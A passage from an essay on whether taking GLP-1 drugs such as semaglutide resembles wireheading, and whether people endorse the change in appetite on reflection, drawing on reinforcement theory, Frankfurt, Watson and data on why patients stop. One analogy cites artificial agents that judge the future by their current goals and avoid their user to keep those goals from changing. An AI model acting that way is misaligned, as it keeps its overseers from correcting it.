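| Does the outside goal improve? | No | Usually gets worse | Yes, blood sugar falls | Often, through lower weight and blood sugar |
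| Does the act reinforce itself? | Strongly | Strongly | No | Apparently not |
| Do other checks still work? | Only weakly | Poorly | Mostly | Partly |

Like GLP-1, insulin is a signal. It makes cells take up sugar from the blood, and people with type 1 diabetes inject it because their pancreas makes little or none. Nobody calls this wireheading, since the sugar does leave the blood. Semaglutide treats obesity less directly, by changing how much people eat, but the weight loss is just as real. Taking it is a bigger departure from normal biology than replacing a missing hormone, but that alone doesn't make it a worse way to lose weight.

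Semaglutide compares less well with insulin on the last question. Too much insulin can be fatal, but people can check their blood sugar with a meter in seconds. People on semaglutide have no similar meter to detect a shortage of protein or thiamine. In this respect the drug is somewhat like heroin, which weakens the brain's response to rising carbon dioxide, so people can stop breathing without feeling that they need air. But undernourishment usually takes weeks to develop, not minutes, so the person or their doctor has time to notice.

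No single question settles whether taking a GLP-1 drug is wireheading. For example, a patient who takes morphine after surgery wants the signal itself, an end to the pain, and is not making a mistake. The most important questions are probably whether the act reinforces itself and whether other checks still work, because they determine whether someone who has made a mistake can find out and stop. The answers also depend on the person, and for semaglutide they would be much worse if the person had anorexia.

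### The reinforcement dilemma

People who take GLP-1 drugs choose to make food less rewarding, which poses a problem for the theory that people simply act to get as much positive reinforcement as possible. According to an argument on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, the drug reduces the reinforcement people get from food, but better health provides some too. If the total is higher on the drug, people weren't maximizing reinforcement before they took it, and if the total is lower, they aren't maximizing it now.

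This conclusion is premature, because people can choose only from the options they have and know about. Someone who ate whatever they liked before semaglutide existed may have been getting the most reinforcement available. If they take the drug now because it offers more, they are still maximizing reinforcement. The dilemma applies only to people who knew about the drug and could get it but delayed taking it.

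How far ahead a maximizer looks also matters. Suppose someone normally gets 10 units of reinforcement a week from food and everything else. On the drug they get 6 a week for the first 26 weeks, while they feel sick and miss their favorite meals, and then 12 a week as their health improves. Over two years, they would get 1,040 units without the drug and 1,092 with it, so a far-sighted maximizer would take it. Someone who looked only six months ahead would compare 260 units without the drug to 156 with it and refuse. The dilemma is therefore a problem only for short-sighted maximizers.

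Another part of the LessWrong argument is that simple maximizers would forget to take the drug and miss their appointments, and that this doesn't happen. But in KFF's poll, about a third of those who had ever taken a GLP-1 drug were no longer taking one. Cost and side effects could explain much of this, so the poll result doesn't support the simple-maximizer theory either.

A far-sighted maximizer should want not only semaglutide but also a safe, permanent version of the rat's electrode, if it offered more reinforcement than anything else. Not everyone would want the electrode. A contributor to the online discussion *AGI and Wireheading* would use a brain-editing machine to become a better person, not to maximize pleasure. This is weak evidence, because the same person admits they might be too scared to use the machine at all. But this kind of choice is a more revealing test than taking semaglutide,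 because the theories disagree about it, whereas most of them are compatible with taking the drug.

### Why people might refuse the electrode

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward shapes what people want but doesn't usually become the main thing they want. When someone enjoys pizza with friends, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it will be fun to see my friends". Few of these thoughts are about reward, so the person mostly learns to want pizza and friends. Someone who has learned to care about dogs would then reject a wireheading electrode, because it would make them stop caring about dogs.

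Turner later limited this argument to methods that learn without a model of the world, but people have such models and use them to plan. One reply, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, argues that even methods without a world model can produce a planner that aims at reward. So the argument gives a plausible reason why people refuse to wirehead but doesn't prove that they will refuse.

In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx offers another reason, which is that reward signals are evidence of value the way light reaching the eye is evidence of distance. An artificial reward is therefore misleading evidence, like an optical illusion. This only partly fits GLP-1 drugs. People on semaglutide know they haven't eaten, but knowing this doesn't bring back their hunger, just as knowing that two lines are the same length doesn't make them look equal. They also don't need to believe the signal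 for it to help them.

### Shard theory

According to shard theory, people's values are many separate desires, or shards, that become active in particular situations. In an interview with the researcher Quintin Pope, Filan (2023) contrasts this picture with a single, coherent maximizer.

Shard theory offers a simple solution to the dilemma. A person's desire for doughnuts is strong when doughnuts are nearby but weak in a doctor's office, so it does little to stop them from accepting a prescription that will lead them to eat fewer doughnuts. This explanation doesn't require any part of the person to compare the total reinforcement with and without the drug. The theory also predicts that fewer patients would accept the prescription with a box of doughnuts in the room.

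This could help explain why people who can't stick to a diet can keep taking semaglutide. A diet requires restraint at 21 meals a week and whenever snacks are around, while an injection requires one decision a week, which people can make when they aren't tempted. Ford's morning resolutions and evening lapses fit this pattern.

But his story also shows a weakness in this explanation. His hunger was constant, so his desire for food was probably active in the doctor's office too. Food noise is a burden because it occurs regardless of the situation. The doughnut experiment wouldn't settle the matter either, because a short-sighted maximizer might also find it harder to accept the drug with doughnuts in view.

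### Planning a change to one's own desires

Byrnes (2021), in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, explains in more detail how someone could choose to change their own desires without aiming at reward. Byrnes compares the mind to a planner with a demon that edits the planner's desires. The planner imagines where different plans would lead and picks the one it finds most desirable now. The demon, which stands for the brain's learning system, compares how much the planner wanted an outcome with how rewarding it was. If the planner gave an outcome 10 points and it brought a reward of −5, the demon makes that outcome less desirable in future.

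The planner usually ends up wanting things such as food and friendship more than reward itself, partly because the first idea that predicts a reward tends to keep the credit for it. A child learns that candy is rewarding, and only years later that brain signals are involved. By then the child already predicts the reward correctly, so there is no prediction error to create a new desire for the signals. Byrnes thinks almost everyone wants to feel good, other things being equal, but almost nobody wants only that.

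People can also foresee changes to their desires and have preferences about those changes. Byrnes would not mind starting to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but would very much mind losing a parent's love for their children.

In this account, hunger changes the value of plans more quickly than learning does. When someone is hungry, the hypothalamus raises the value of any plan that involves eating, and when they are too full, it lowers it. A GLP-1 drug could similarly make ordering dessert less attractive without the person learning anything new. They can predict this change before the first injection and judge it by their desires at the time. For many people, wanting less dessert would be like the change in ice cream preference. A chef might consider it a serious loss. Most people would reject a drug they expected to leave them craving heroin.

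Everitt and colleagues describe some artificial agents that judge the future by their current reward function, even if they expect it to change. If such an agent wants rocks and expects that meeting its user will make it want diamonds, it will avoid the user. Someone who cared only about eating would avoid GLP-1 drugs for the same reason. So people who ask for these drugs to help them eat less must care about something besides eating, and it doesn't have to be reinforcement.

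Patients can still be wrong about how the drug will change them. One of Nadolsky and colleagues' patients realized only in hindsight that she had felt flat on tirzepatide. The high dose may have weakened the desires that would have made her notice something was missing.

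## When is a change to one's own desires endorsed on reflection?

A person endorses a change to their own desires if they approve of it after informed reflection on their goals, rather than merely wanting it in the moment. Many people who take GLP-1 drugs to reduce a hunger they have fought for years probably meet this standard. But the change or an illness can produce the approval, so it matters when people approve and what state they are in.

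### Frankfurt's three addicts

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave a well-known account of approving of one's own desires. A first-order desire is for a thing or an action, such as eating cake. A second-order desire is about another desire, such as wishing one wanted cake less.

People can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving in order to understand them, but does not want to take the drug. Frankfurt uses the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves a person to act.

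He then describes three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates the craving and always fights it without success. He wants to act on his desire to abstain, so he takes the drug against his will. The wanton addict, like an animal or a small child, has no preference about which of his desires he acts on. The willing addict is delighted to be addicted and would try to restore the craving if it faded. His will is not free, because he would take the drug whatever he thought of the craving, but Frankfurt says he still takes it "of his own free will" because he wants the craving to move him to act.

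Before taking Mounjaro, Paul Ford resembled the unwilling addict, making resolutions in the morning and eating compulsively in the evening. Such a person could end the conflict by losing the craving, which GLP-1 drugs can bring about, or by deciding that their appetite is fine as it is.

### Watson's objection

Watson (1975) objects in *Free Agency* that a second-order desire is still only a desire. It adds another competing desire to a conflict without explaining why that one should prevail. Someone may want to want less food but also want to remain a person who loves eating. A third-order desire could favor one of these, but another could oppose it, and so on without end. Frankfurt had tried to stop this regress by saying a decisive commitment to one desire "resounds" through all the higher orders. Watson calls this arbitrary because it amounts to refusing to go any higher.

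Watson thinks the important difference is between desiring something and valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racket, but he sees nothing good in doing so. A person's values are the aims and principles they would defend as part of a good life "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment". People usually start by asking what is worth doing, not which desires to have. A patient who values hiking with friends more than large dinners therefore has a reason to want a smaller appetite, and this second-order desire gets its authority from that reason.

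This standard also excludes some second-order desires. Watson points out that upbringing can leave people with aversions they see no justification for, such as a horror of divorce. Someone raised to be ashamed of eating might want less appetite without believing, on reflection, that it would improve their life.

Watson sees value in hunger, since people value dining partly because they have an appetite for it. Losing the appetite would therefore mean losing something of worth. Watson notes that it is uncomfortable to imagine a life in which hunger is always eliminated and "insipid capsules" provide the nourishment. A person can endorse having a smaller appetite and still regret what they lose with it, just as someone who sees the value of sex can choose celibacy for the sake of something they value more.

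### Frankfurt's replies

According to Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (2016), Frankfurt later admitted that his talk of commitments that resound was "terribly obscure". He then compared accepting a desire to checking a sum. Someone could go on checking forever, but stopping isn't arbitrary once the results agree and they expect further checks to agree too.

In his lecture notes on this reply, *Identification*, Holton (2009) explains that Frankfurt means accepting a desire as one's own, which doesn't require approving of it. Holton also doubts that the comparison with a sum fits conflicts between desires, because a sum has one right answer, while a person might choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

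Frankfurt then proposed instead that the regress stops when a person is satisfied with their desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describes this satisfaction as an absence of "restlessness or resistance". It doesn't require any further desire or judgment, so there is nothing for a higher desire to approve. Peeters objects that a person might feel no resistance because they are resigned, depressed or bored.

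One of Nadolsky and colleagues' patients realized only after a break from tirzepatide that she had felt flat on it. Before the break, she apparently felt no urge to change her condition. Frankfurt could reply that she wasn't satisfied in his sense, because he requires some awareness of one's own state. In that case, a patient's apparent satisfaction is good evidence of endorsement only if the drug leaves that awareness intact.

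In *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) argues that to care about something is to want to go on wanting it, and to be ready to refresh the desire if it fades. Before the first injection, patients could ask themselves which desires they would try to get back if they faded. Someone who would be glad never to think about doughnuts again doesn't care about doughnuts in this sense, however often they eat them. The same person might care a lot about looking forward to Sunday lunch with their family.

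### Removing a desire instead of resisting it

Ryan and Savulescu use a higher-order account of autonomy to defend semaglutide. They compare it with Antabuse, which makes people sick if they drink alcohol, and with bariatric surgery, which makes people feel full or even sick if they eat too much. Both often leave the unwanted desire in place, and it can still dominate a person's thoughts. Semaglutide removes the desire and frees the person's attention for other goals. They write that, in a way, it "enables a person to choose their own desires".

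A drinker on Antabuse who turns down a beer may do so only to avoid vomiting. They may have taken the pill that morning for the sake of their children, but that evening they stay sober for a different reason. By contrast, someone on semaglutide who turns down dessert may simply not want it, which is what they were hoping for.

However, semaglutide often causes nausea, and in mice much of the weight loss depends on a brain region that can trigger nausea. If a person skips dessert because the last one made them ill, the drug is working much as Antabuse does. "Choose" is also too strong a word, because patients can choose a dose but not which desires it weakens. Two of Nadolsky and colleagues' patients wanted to keep their motivation to exercise but lost it. By Ryan and Savulescu's own standard, the drug reduced these women's autonomy in that respect, even if it increased their control over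 eating.

### Desire as a way of seeing value

In *The risks of erasing our desire with Ozempic*, the philosopher Uku Tooming argues that treating desire as an alien force or a disease ignores its part in how people see what is valuable. In Tooming's view, a desire not only pushes people to act but also directs their attention to whatever bears on it and makes them feel good about the prospect of satisfying it. A hungry cook at a market, for example, notices which tomatoes are ripe.

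Tooming accepts that cravings can feel like an outside force to someone like Eugene, a hypothetical man who struggles with his weight because he strongly desires any cake or ice cream he sees. But Tooming would prefer such people to reshape their desires through imagination, and claims that training in mental imagery can produce longer-lasting changes in what people find appealing.

Only some desires reveal something good about their objects. The squash player's urge to hit his opponent doesn't reveal anything good about hitting him. Food noise can be similar, since someone who can't stop thinking about the fridge during a meeting isn't appreciating food in any useful way. Tooming's worry applies better to the pleasure of choosing and preparing a meal, which a person might lose along with the noise.

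The evidence for imagery training is thin. Tooming cites a correlation between vivid images of food and strong cravings, but strong cravings might cause the vivid images. A reader who takes Ozempic for diabetes replied that the paper behind this claim had concluded only that techniques for making such images less vivid "might usefully be deployed" against cravings. Tooming's alternative would need a trial showing that the training changes what people eat for months or years. Trials of semaglutide have already shown this kind of lasting effect, though only while people keep taking it. If imagery training worked, its effects might last longer, because people would keep the skill.

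The same reader also denied that Ozempic had weakened his desires. He said he was now satisfied with 4 to 6 ounces of steak instead of 12, and with a couple of bites of ice cream. This is one person's report, but it describes a smaller appetite without a loss of interest in food.

People may not have to choose between the two methods. Ford thought he had already learned good habits but couldn't use them until the noise stopped. A drug might similarly make it easier for someone like Eugene to imagine a meal calmly and decide what he wants from it.

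### The wirehead who approves afterwards

Suppose someone refuses a wireheading electrode, receives it anyway and then says they were wrong to refuse. In *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead*, Sotala (2010) argues that this approval doesn't show the refusal was a mistake, because the procedure changed what the person wants. Sotala imagines an "anti-wirehead", whose brain has been altered so that they feel excruciating pain and seek to stay in it. They would resist any attempt to end the pain, but that wouldn't make it right to have altered them.

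People can sometimes be mistaken about what they want, although Sotala concludes that they can't. A commenter gives the example of someone who doesn't want to try sushi, tries it under pressure and then eats it all the time. We would naturally say this person was mistaken. Another commenter explains that refusing an electrode that causes intense pleasure is different, because the person refusing it is right about how it would feel, whereas the person who refused sushi wrongly expected to dislike it.

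Later approval therefore counts for more when experience has corrected a false expectation, as when a patient feared constant nausea on semaglutide and had none. But a patient who loved cooking, lost interest in it on the drug and so no longer minds the loss may have learned nothing.

Frankfurt's theory doesn't exclude the happy wirehead. In the lectures he published in 2005, he says a desire is a person's own if they identify with it now, "whether or not it was he that caused himself to have" it. A wirehead who wholeheartedly accepts the craving for stimulation is much like the willing addict. Frankfurt asks whether the desire belongs to the person, and this may be the right answer to that question. To decide whether they endorsed the change on reflection, we also need to know how they came to approve of it.

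### The person with anorexia who approves of losing hunger

Some people with anorexia might welcome a GLP-1 drug because it would make starving easier. Their approval doesn't come from the treatment, as the wirehead's does. They may have wanted less hunger for years and may still want it on the drug. In Frankfurt's terms, they resemble the unwilling addict, with hunger as the craving they hate. The loss of hunger would be a benefit on Ryan and Savulescu's argument from autonomy alone, although they also weigh the risks to health.

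Watson's account does a little better. He notes that a strong desire, or a drug, can temporarily affect a person's judgment of what is good, so that they later regret trusting it. Starvation can affect judgment too, but anorexia may last for years, and there may be no cool moment in which the person would say something different.

Taylor (1976), in *Responsibility for Self*, argues that people can also go wrong in how they describe their own desires. Someone who struggles with overeating might see it as a choice between dignity and degradation, or as a matter of cholesterol and being able to climb stairs. Taylor imagines a critic who says the talk of degradation really comes from a childhood fear of punishment or of losing a parent's love. He doesn't decide who is right, but insists that such descriptions can be more or less faithful to reality, and that they partly shape what things mean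 to a person. Someone with anorexia could know every medical fact about starvation and still be badly wrong to see each meal as a defeat.

### Five conditions

The table applies five possible conditions for endorsement to these cases. It assumes that the wirehead refused the electrode beforehand.

| Condition | Wirehead who approves afterwards | Person with anorexia on a GLP-1 drug |
|---|---|---|
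| Approves both before and after | Fails | Can pass |
| Approval doesn't depend on the altered signal | Fails | Can pass, though it may depend on the illness |
| Has accurate information | Can pass | Often fails |
| Can reverse the change | Passes if someone can switch off the electrode | Passes for the drug, but not for all the harm |
| Can still notice harm and respond to it | Probably fails | Usually fails |

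Requiring a person to approve of the change both before and after it excludes this wirehead, but not one who asked for the electrode and stayed glad to have it. The requirement may also be too strict. Ford didn't start Ozempic to change his appetite, but he had wanted to be free of his hunger for about twenty years, which is better evidence that he endorsed the change than a signed consent form would be.

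One can test whether a person's approval of the change depends on the altered satiety signal by stopping the drug and asking them again. With semaglutide, this means waiting five to seven weeks for the drug to leave the blood. The second answer may still be biased, because returning hunger can also affect judgment. The best evidence that someone endorses the change is that they approve of it both on and off the drug.

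For anorexia, the comparable check is to ask again once the person has been eating enough for some time. There is a reason to trust this later answer more than the earlier one, even though recovery also changes what people want. Starvation tends to narrow a person's concerns to food and weight, while recovery lets them consider their work and friendships as well.

Accurate information has to cover likely muscle loss and the likely return of weight after stopping the drug. It should also cover the risk of emotional flatness, but nobody knows how common that is, so for now even a careful patient has to decide without knowing one of the things that matters most.

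Ryan and Savulescu see it as an advantage of semaglutide that patients can stop taking it, whereas bariatric surgery is hard and sometimes impossible to reverse. Being able to stop makes a mistaken choice less harmful, but a patient's approval of the change is no more genuine because of it. It also helps only people who would choose to stop; Olds's rats, which pressed a pedal to stimulate their own brains, could have stepped off at any time but kept pressing.

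The ability to notice harm is the condition that best separates both hard cases from ordinary use. People meet it if bad news can still change their mind, even if they knowingly accept some danger, as mountaineers do. Patients could protect this ability by deciding before treatment what would make them stop or lower the dose, such as fainting or losing interest in their friends, and by asking someone close to them to watch for it. This is less likely to work in anorexia, because the person may keep lowering the weight at which they promised to stop. A doctor then has good reason to refuse the drug, even if the patient sincerely approves of it.

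### Why people stop

If many people came to regret their smaller appetites, we would expect them to stop taking the drugs, and many people do stop. *Study points to copay price as reason people stop taking GLP-1 medication* (Eldridge, 2026) reports a study in which three out of four patients quit within a year. *Beyond efficacy* reports that 32% of patients were still on treatment after a year in the largest study of Americans with commercial insurance who had obesity but not diabetes. The figure was 47% for semaglutide and 19% for liraglutide. Fewer people stop within a year in some other countries, with 41% stopping in a UK study and 21% among Danes with diabetes.

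Few people who stop taking GLP-1 drugs seem to do so because they no longer want a smaller appetite. *Real-world semaglutide in obesity cohort* reports why 103 of the 211 people who started semaglutide stopped within a year. The table converts the paper's percentages into numbers of people.

| Reason for stopping | People | Did they change their mind about the goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Too little weight loss | 23 | Probably not |
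| Side effects | 22 | Probably not |
| Lost contact with the researchers | 16 | Unknown |
| Cost | 12 | Probably not |
| Reached the weight they wanted | 11 | Probably not |
| Switched to another obesity treatment | 10 | Probably not |
| Personal reasons | 6 | Possibly |
| No reason given | 3 | Unknown |

Even if everyone in the "possibly" and "unknown" rows had changed their mind, they would number only 25, or 12% of those who started. Some who stopped because of side effects may have disliked how the drug changed their desires, but 90% of the side effects patients reported were gastrointestinal.

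Most studies can't show whether patients endorse the change in their appetite on reflection. The review *Persistence in GLP-1–Based Therapy Among Adults with Obesity and Type 2 Diabetes* found that only two of seven studies recorded why patients stopped. In one of these, 68.6% of the people who stopped liraglutide cited side effects, and the other 31.4% said it didn't work or switched to another drug. Those categories cover everyone who stopped, so the results can't identify anyone who did so because they missed being hungry.

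Cost clearly affects whether people stay on the drugs. Eldridge reports that more than 80% of patients failed to keep to their treatment when their costs exceeded $75, though this can include missed doses as well as quitting. *Beyond efficacy* concludes that cost is the main reason Americans stop. *Real‐world titration, persistence & weight loss of semaglutide and tirzepatide* reports that patients with consistent insurance coverage at one clinic stayed on the drugs longer than patients in earlier studies of ordinary care. It also notes that only 7–11% of participants stopped in the trials that led to the drugs' approval. Trial participants get close support and are probably more committed than most patients, but if the drugs themselves often made people regret the change, we would expect more of them to have quit.

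Side effects also seem to make more people quit in ordinary care than in trials. *Beyond Weight Loss* reports that only about 4% of people on the drugs left the main semaglutide and tirzepatide trials because of gastrointestinal problems, and suggests that slower dose increases and close monitoring helped. A patient who quits because of vomiting may still endorse the goal but find this way of reaching it unbearable.

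Staying on a drug is weak evidence of endorsement, since someone may stay on it without noticing that they feel flat. Restarting is stronger evidence, because people who have been off the drug for a while choose with their hunger at least partly restored. *More Than Half of Adults With T2DM Who Discontinue GLP-1 Receptor Agonists* (Gotkine and Sohrabi, 2026) reports that most people with type 2 diabetes who stop taking the drugs restart within a year. But many of them may want better blood sugar more than a smaller appetite. A better test would be to wait until the drug has left the blood of people who stopped only because of cost, then ask whether they would take it again if it were free.

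## Do social pressure and the lack of effort undermine the choice?

The choice to have a smaller appetite can be a person's own even if it takes little effort, so calling GLP-1 drugs an easy way out doesn't undermine it. Social pressure is a more serious problem. Some people may want to be thinner mainly because others treat them badly for being fat, and a patient whose doctor won't operate until they lose weight may have little choice about taking the drug.

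### The easy way out

Ryan and Savulescu cite Rosenfield's essay "Why Ozempic Is Cheating", which calls it common wisdom that losing weight is "not supposed to be easy". Synapsis' *Ozempic Face, Unmerited Body* (2023) describes famous women who answered rumors about Ozempic by stressing that they already controlled their weight in other ways. According to an essay in UnHerd, Victorian doctors were already treating appetite as a sign of poor character, especially in women.

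It can also affect who gets the drugs. When Germany decided not to fund Wegovy publicly, a health ministry spokesperson said that using weight-loss drugs was a matter of individual responsibility and lifestyle.

Ryan and Savulescu reply that losing weight on semaglutide still takes effort. Patients have to keep taking the drug, put up with side effects and, for the best results, exercise and watch what they eat. Many also have to seek treatment from doctors who look down on them. Ryan and Savulescu compare these patients to athletes who take drugs that make training more bearable but still have to train hard.

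This reply is true of many patients but not all. Greer (2026), in *Food unease*, mentions a woman who lost more than 100 pounds and found it easy, because the treatment had changed how food tasted and felt in her mouth. If weight loss on a drug were acceptable only when it took effort, she would have done something wrong. A more convincing reply is that weight loss doesn't have to take effort to be acceptable. A drug can make a race unfair because a race tests what athletes can do under shared rules. But losing weight for one's health is not a contest, so an easier method that works as well is better.

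Effort matters to someone whose goal is to prove that they can resist temptation. A GLP-1 drug weakens the temptation, so losing weight on it doesn't show that they could have resisted without the drug. If they took their weight loss as proof of willpower, they would be making a mistake much like wireheading.

### Resisting an appetite or having a moderate one

The philosopher Matthew Haug, in *The Ozempic era should change how we think about self-control*, uses a distinction from Aristotle to question whether willpower deserves so much credit. Suppose two people at a buffet each eat one plate. One badly wants a second and forces herself to refuse it, while the other has had enough. Aristotle called the first kind of moderation *enkrateia*, or continence, and the second *sophrosyne*, or temperance. He thought temperance was the better state, though many people would admire the first diner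 more.

Haug argues that GLP-1 drugs bring people closer to temperance by weakening temptation. They don't make people more continent, because they don't help anyone resist a strong temptation. A thin person may never have been tempted much, and so may get credit for "winning a battle that they never had to fight". Haug adds that people with a lot of self-control mostly plan ahead to avoid temptation instead of fighting it. A weekly injection could count as this kind of planning.

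However, Aristotle's temperate person reliably enjoys the right things in the right amounts because practice has brought their desires into line with their judgment. Someone whose moderation wears off a few weeks after the last dose has a temperate person's appetite without the settled character. Aristotle also considered it a fault to take too little pleasure in things like food. He called this insensibility and thought hardly anyone had it, but too high a dose of a GLP-1 drug might produce something similar.

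Jordan suggests in *The Obesity Market* that the drugs give people a chance to practice temperance. Paul Ford's experience fits this, since he could use his good habits only once the food noise stopped. But most people regain weight after stopping the drugs, so the practice doesn't usually seem to be enough once hunger returns.

An essay in Law & Liberty objects that looking for the right drug replaces self-examination. It cites Saint Paul, who did the things he hated and came to understand himself better through that struggle. Some people may learn from struggling with food, but Ford had organized his life around that struggle for about twenty years, and it is hard to see what another twenty would have taught him. A person can also examine their desires first and then decide to weaken one with a drug.

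### How people judge weight loss on Ozempic

In *Even with diet and exercise, Ozempic use reduces perceived effort and praiseworthiness* (2025), Bachmakova, Buyukbabani and colleagues, including Ryan and Savulescu, tested what Americans think of people who lose weight with Ozempic. They recruited 1,041 people for two online experiments and analyzed the answers of 985. Each participant read about Susan or Jim, who had always been significantly overweight and then lost 50 pounds (23 kg) in a year. Depending on the version, the character had started exercising and eating a healthy diet, started using Ozempic, or done both.

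Participants then rated the character on scales from 0 to 100. The table shows the average ratings in the second, larger experiment. The last column gives the effect size η², the share of the variation in ratings that the method of weight loss explains.

| Rating | Diet and exercise | Both | Ozempic only | η² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 71.3 | 61.9 | 43.2 | 0.30 |
| Praise | 88.9 | 83.4 | 71.8 | 0.14 |
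| Change in values | 48.6 | 43.9 | 36.5 | 0.04 |
| Change as a person | 57.3 | 53.3 | 50.7 | 0.01 |

The first experiment gave similar results, with effect sizes of 0.37 for effort and 0.17 for praise. It included no questions about values, and the difference in how much the character had changed as a person was not statistically significant.

The method strongly affected how much effort people saw but affected their praise less. Even the character who only used Ozempic scored above 70 for praise, which suggests that most participants thought less of the achievement without condemning it.

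Participants gave less credit to the character who combined Ozempic with exercise and a healthy diet than to the one who relied on exercise and diet alone, even though both stories described the exercise and diet in the same words. Bachmakova and colleagues suggest that participants assumed the drug made dieting easier. That would be a reasonable guess, but participants may not have thought about the other difficulties, such as side effects and gossip. In earlier research on weight-loss surgery, people judged patients less harshly after learning how much effort was still involved.

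These experiments measure people's judgments but can't show whether those judgments are right. Participants could be right that the Ozempic user made less effort but wrong to think the user therefore deserves less praise. They could also be right that the user's values had changed less, but that is no criticism, because someone who has wanted to eat less for years doesn't need new values, only an appetite that fits their existing ones.

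The stories also gave no reason for taking the drug, so participants may have relied on stereotypes. Their ratings might have been different if Susan had been taking it for a heart condition.

### Where the two desires come from

The other objection is that social conditions produce both the weight and the wish to lose it. In *The Ozempic Era* (2025), Schmidt and Hagenaars argue that US food policy stalled because people wrongly assumed obesity was a personal failing. As ultra-processed food spread after 1980, companies promoted the idea that individuals could control their weight, and drew attention to exercise instead of diet.

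In *Weighty matters*, Räsänen and Ahola-Launonen (2025) apply this kind of criticism to Ryan and Savulescu's defense of semaglutide. They argue that treating a drug as the solution to a health problem that society produced makes changing society seem less urgent. They also reject the idea that autonomy is simply individual choice, because stigma, discrimination and economic inequality shape what people choose. Their criticism is most damaging to Ryan and Savulescu's claim that semaglutide promotes autonomy even for people who want to lose weight for their looks, since stigma affects which bodies people find attractive.

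A desire's social origin doesn't by itself show that it isn't the person's own. If it did, the objection would apply to the appetite as well as to the wish to reduce it. Someone surrounded by cheap snacks and advertising may owe much of their craving to food companies, and much of their wish to be thinner to people who mock fat bodies. Rejecting both desires would leave them with no view about the drug. They need to ask which desire they still have reason to act on once they know where each came from.

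One way to judge whether social pressure undermines a person's choice to take a GLP-1 drug is to ask whether they would still want it if nobody treated heavier people worse. Someone who wants to control their diabetes or climb stairs comfortably probably would, while someone who mainly wants strangers to stop staring might not. The answer is only a rough guide, because people may find it hard to imagine such a society, and stigma may have shaped the standards they judge by.

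Even someone who would answer no may be choosing sensibly. Ryan and Savulescu cite research in which people who felt they had suffered discrimination over their weight were about 2.5 times as likely as others to have a mood or anxiety disorder. Escaping that treatment could be a real benefit. Handing a wallet to a mugger is also sensible, but that does not excuse the mugger. In such cases, the objection is mainly a reason for society to change, not evidence that the person was wrong to take the drug.

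Ryan and Savulescu accept that governments might use the drugs to avoid difficult decisions about food and working conditions. They reply that this is a reason to hold governments to account, not to deny patients treatment. This seems right, because withholding semaglutide from someone with heart disease would not make healthy food cheaper.

They also point out that few governments subsidized the drugs for weight loss, so governments had not yet come to rely on them. That is less reassuring now that Medicare offers some of them cheaply. Greer notes that in November 2025 the US government announced a deal to sell the drugs more cheaply, soon after it cut food assistance for low-income families. The two decisions could have had separate causes, but together they show how a government can make it easier to suppress hunger while making it harder to buy food. Minerva (2025) concludes in *Ethical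 Issues Related to the Use of GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists* that the benefits probably outweigh risks such as greater inequality if regulation is strong.

Jesudason (2026), in *Appetite apocalypse*, takes the political worry much further and imagines rulers using such drugs to weaken a population's appetite for justice as well as for food. There is no evidence that GLP-1 drugs make people care less about injustice. If a drug did, and a government gave it to people to keep them quiet, they would not have chosen the change.

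### Stories about food

Greer, a philosopher who works in fat studies, a field that examines how societies treat fat people, argues that talk about the drugs also affects people who don't take them. She uses "fat" as a neutral description, and borrows the term "master narratives" for the widely shared stories through which people understand themselves. She identifies four about GLP-1 drugs:

- The drugs are a miracle, as though nothing less could stop fat people from eating themselves to death.
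- They will bring an end to fatness and the eating habits that people blame for it.
- They make losing weight simple, so anyone who refuses them is being difficult.
- They silence food noise, which is a defect in fat people that needs to be removed.

Greer argues that these stories cause "food unease", in which hunger and eating become unpleasant or get in the way of life. A woman who used to look forward to lunch might start to wonder whether that is a symptom. Greer points out that food noise has no agreed medical definition that separates it from ordinary hunger. She also cites research suggesting that people praise fat patients for avoiding food in ways they would call disordered in someone thin.

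Greer draws on media coverage, other research and her own experience as someone who has chosen not to take the drugs. These sources show that the stories exist, but not how often they cause unease. The stories also can't explain all the distress people report. Ford's trouble with food began long before anyone talked about Ozempic, although older ideas about dieting may have contributed to it.

The stories can still undermine a choice by misleading people. Greer cites an analysis of 749 news articles, none of which emphasized that many people will probably still be fat on the drugs. She says larger people typically lose at most about 10% of their weight, which is less than the average in the main trials of semaglutide and tirzepatide. But a 325-pound person who loses 15% still weighs about 276 pounds. If they took the drug expecting to become thin, they based their decision on a false belief.

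Greer accepts that some people may take a GLP-1 drug to feel more at ease with food. By that standard, taking one helped Ford, but not a user Greer quotes who became afraid of solid food on Ozempic. The standard leaves room for individual choice because it depends on how each person wants to relate to food, not on whether they have lost weight.

### When refusing has a price

The clearest threat to free choice comes from doctors who make weight loss a condition of treatment. Freeman and Emerick, in *Ozempic, Coerced Weight-Loss, and Threats to Rationality*, point out that some patients must already get below a BMI limit before surgery. They expect more doctors to require patients to take a GLP-1 drug first, because diets usually fail and the drugs are becoming cheaper. A patient who needs a new hip might then accept the drug without wanting a smaller appetite.

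This is a prediction, and Freeman and Emerick don't show how often it happens. Not every weight limit is coercive. If a patient's weight makes an operation much more dangerous, a surgeon who says so is giving them information they need. But if the limit has no good medical basis, or the surgeon won't discuss other ways to reduce the risk, the patient's consent to the drug is poor evidence that they endorse what it does to their desires.

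Freeman and Emerick also expect doctors to see fat patients who refuse the drugs as irrational. A doctor who thinks a patient makes bad decisions may give less weight to that patient's reports of pain or new symptoms. Patients who foresee this might accept a prescription just to be taken seriously.

Refusing a GLP-1 drug can be as well considered as accepting one. Someone may refuse because they love cooking, have recovered from an eating disorder or are unwilling to take a drug for life. To learn whether a patient has thought about the decision, a doctor should ask for their reasons whether they accept or refuse.
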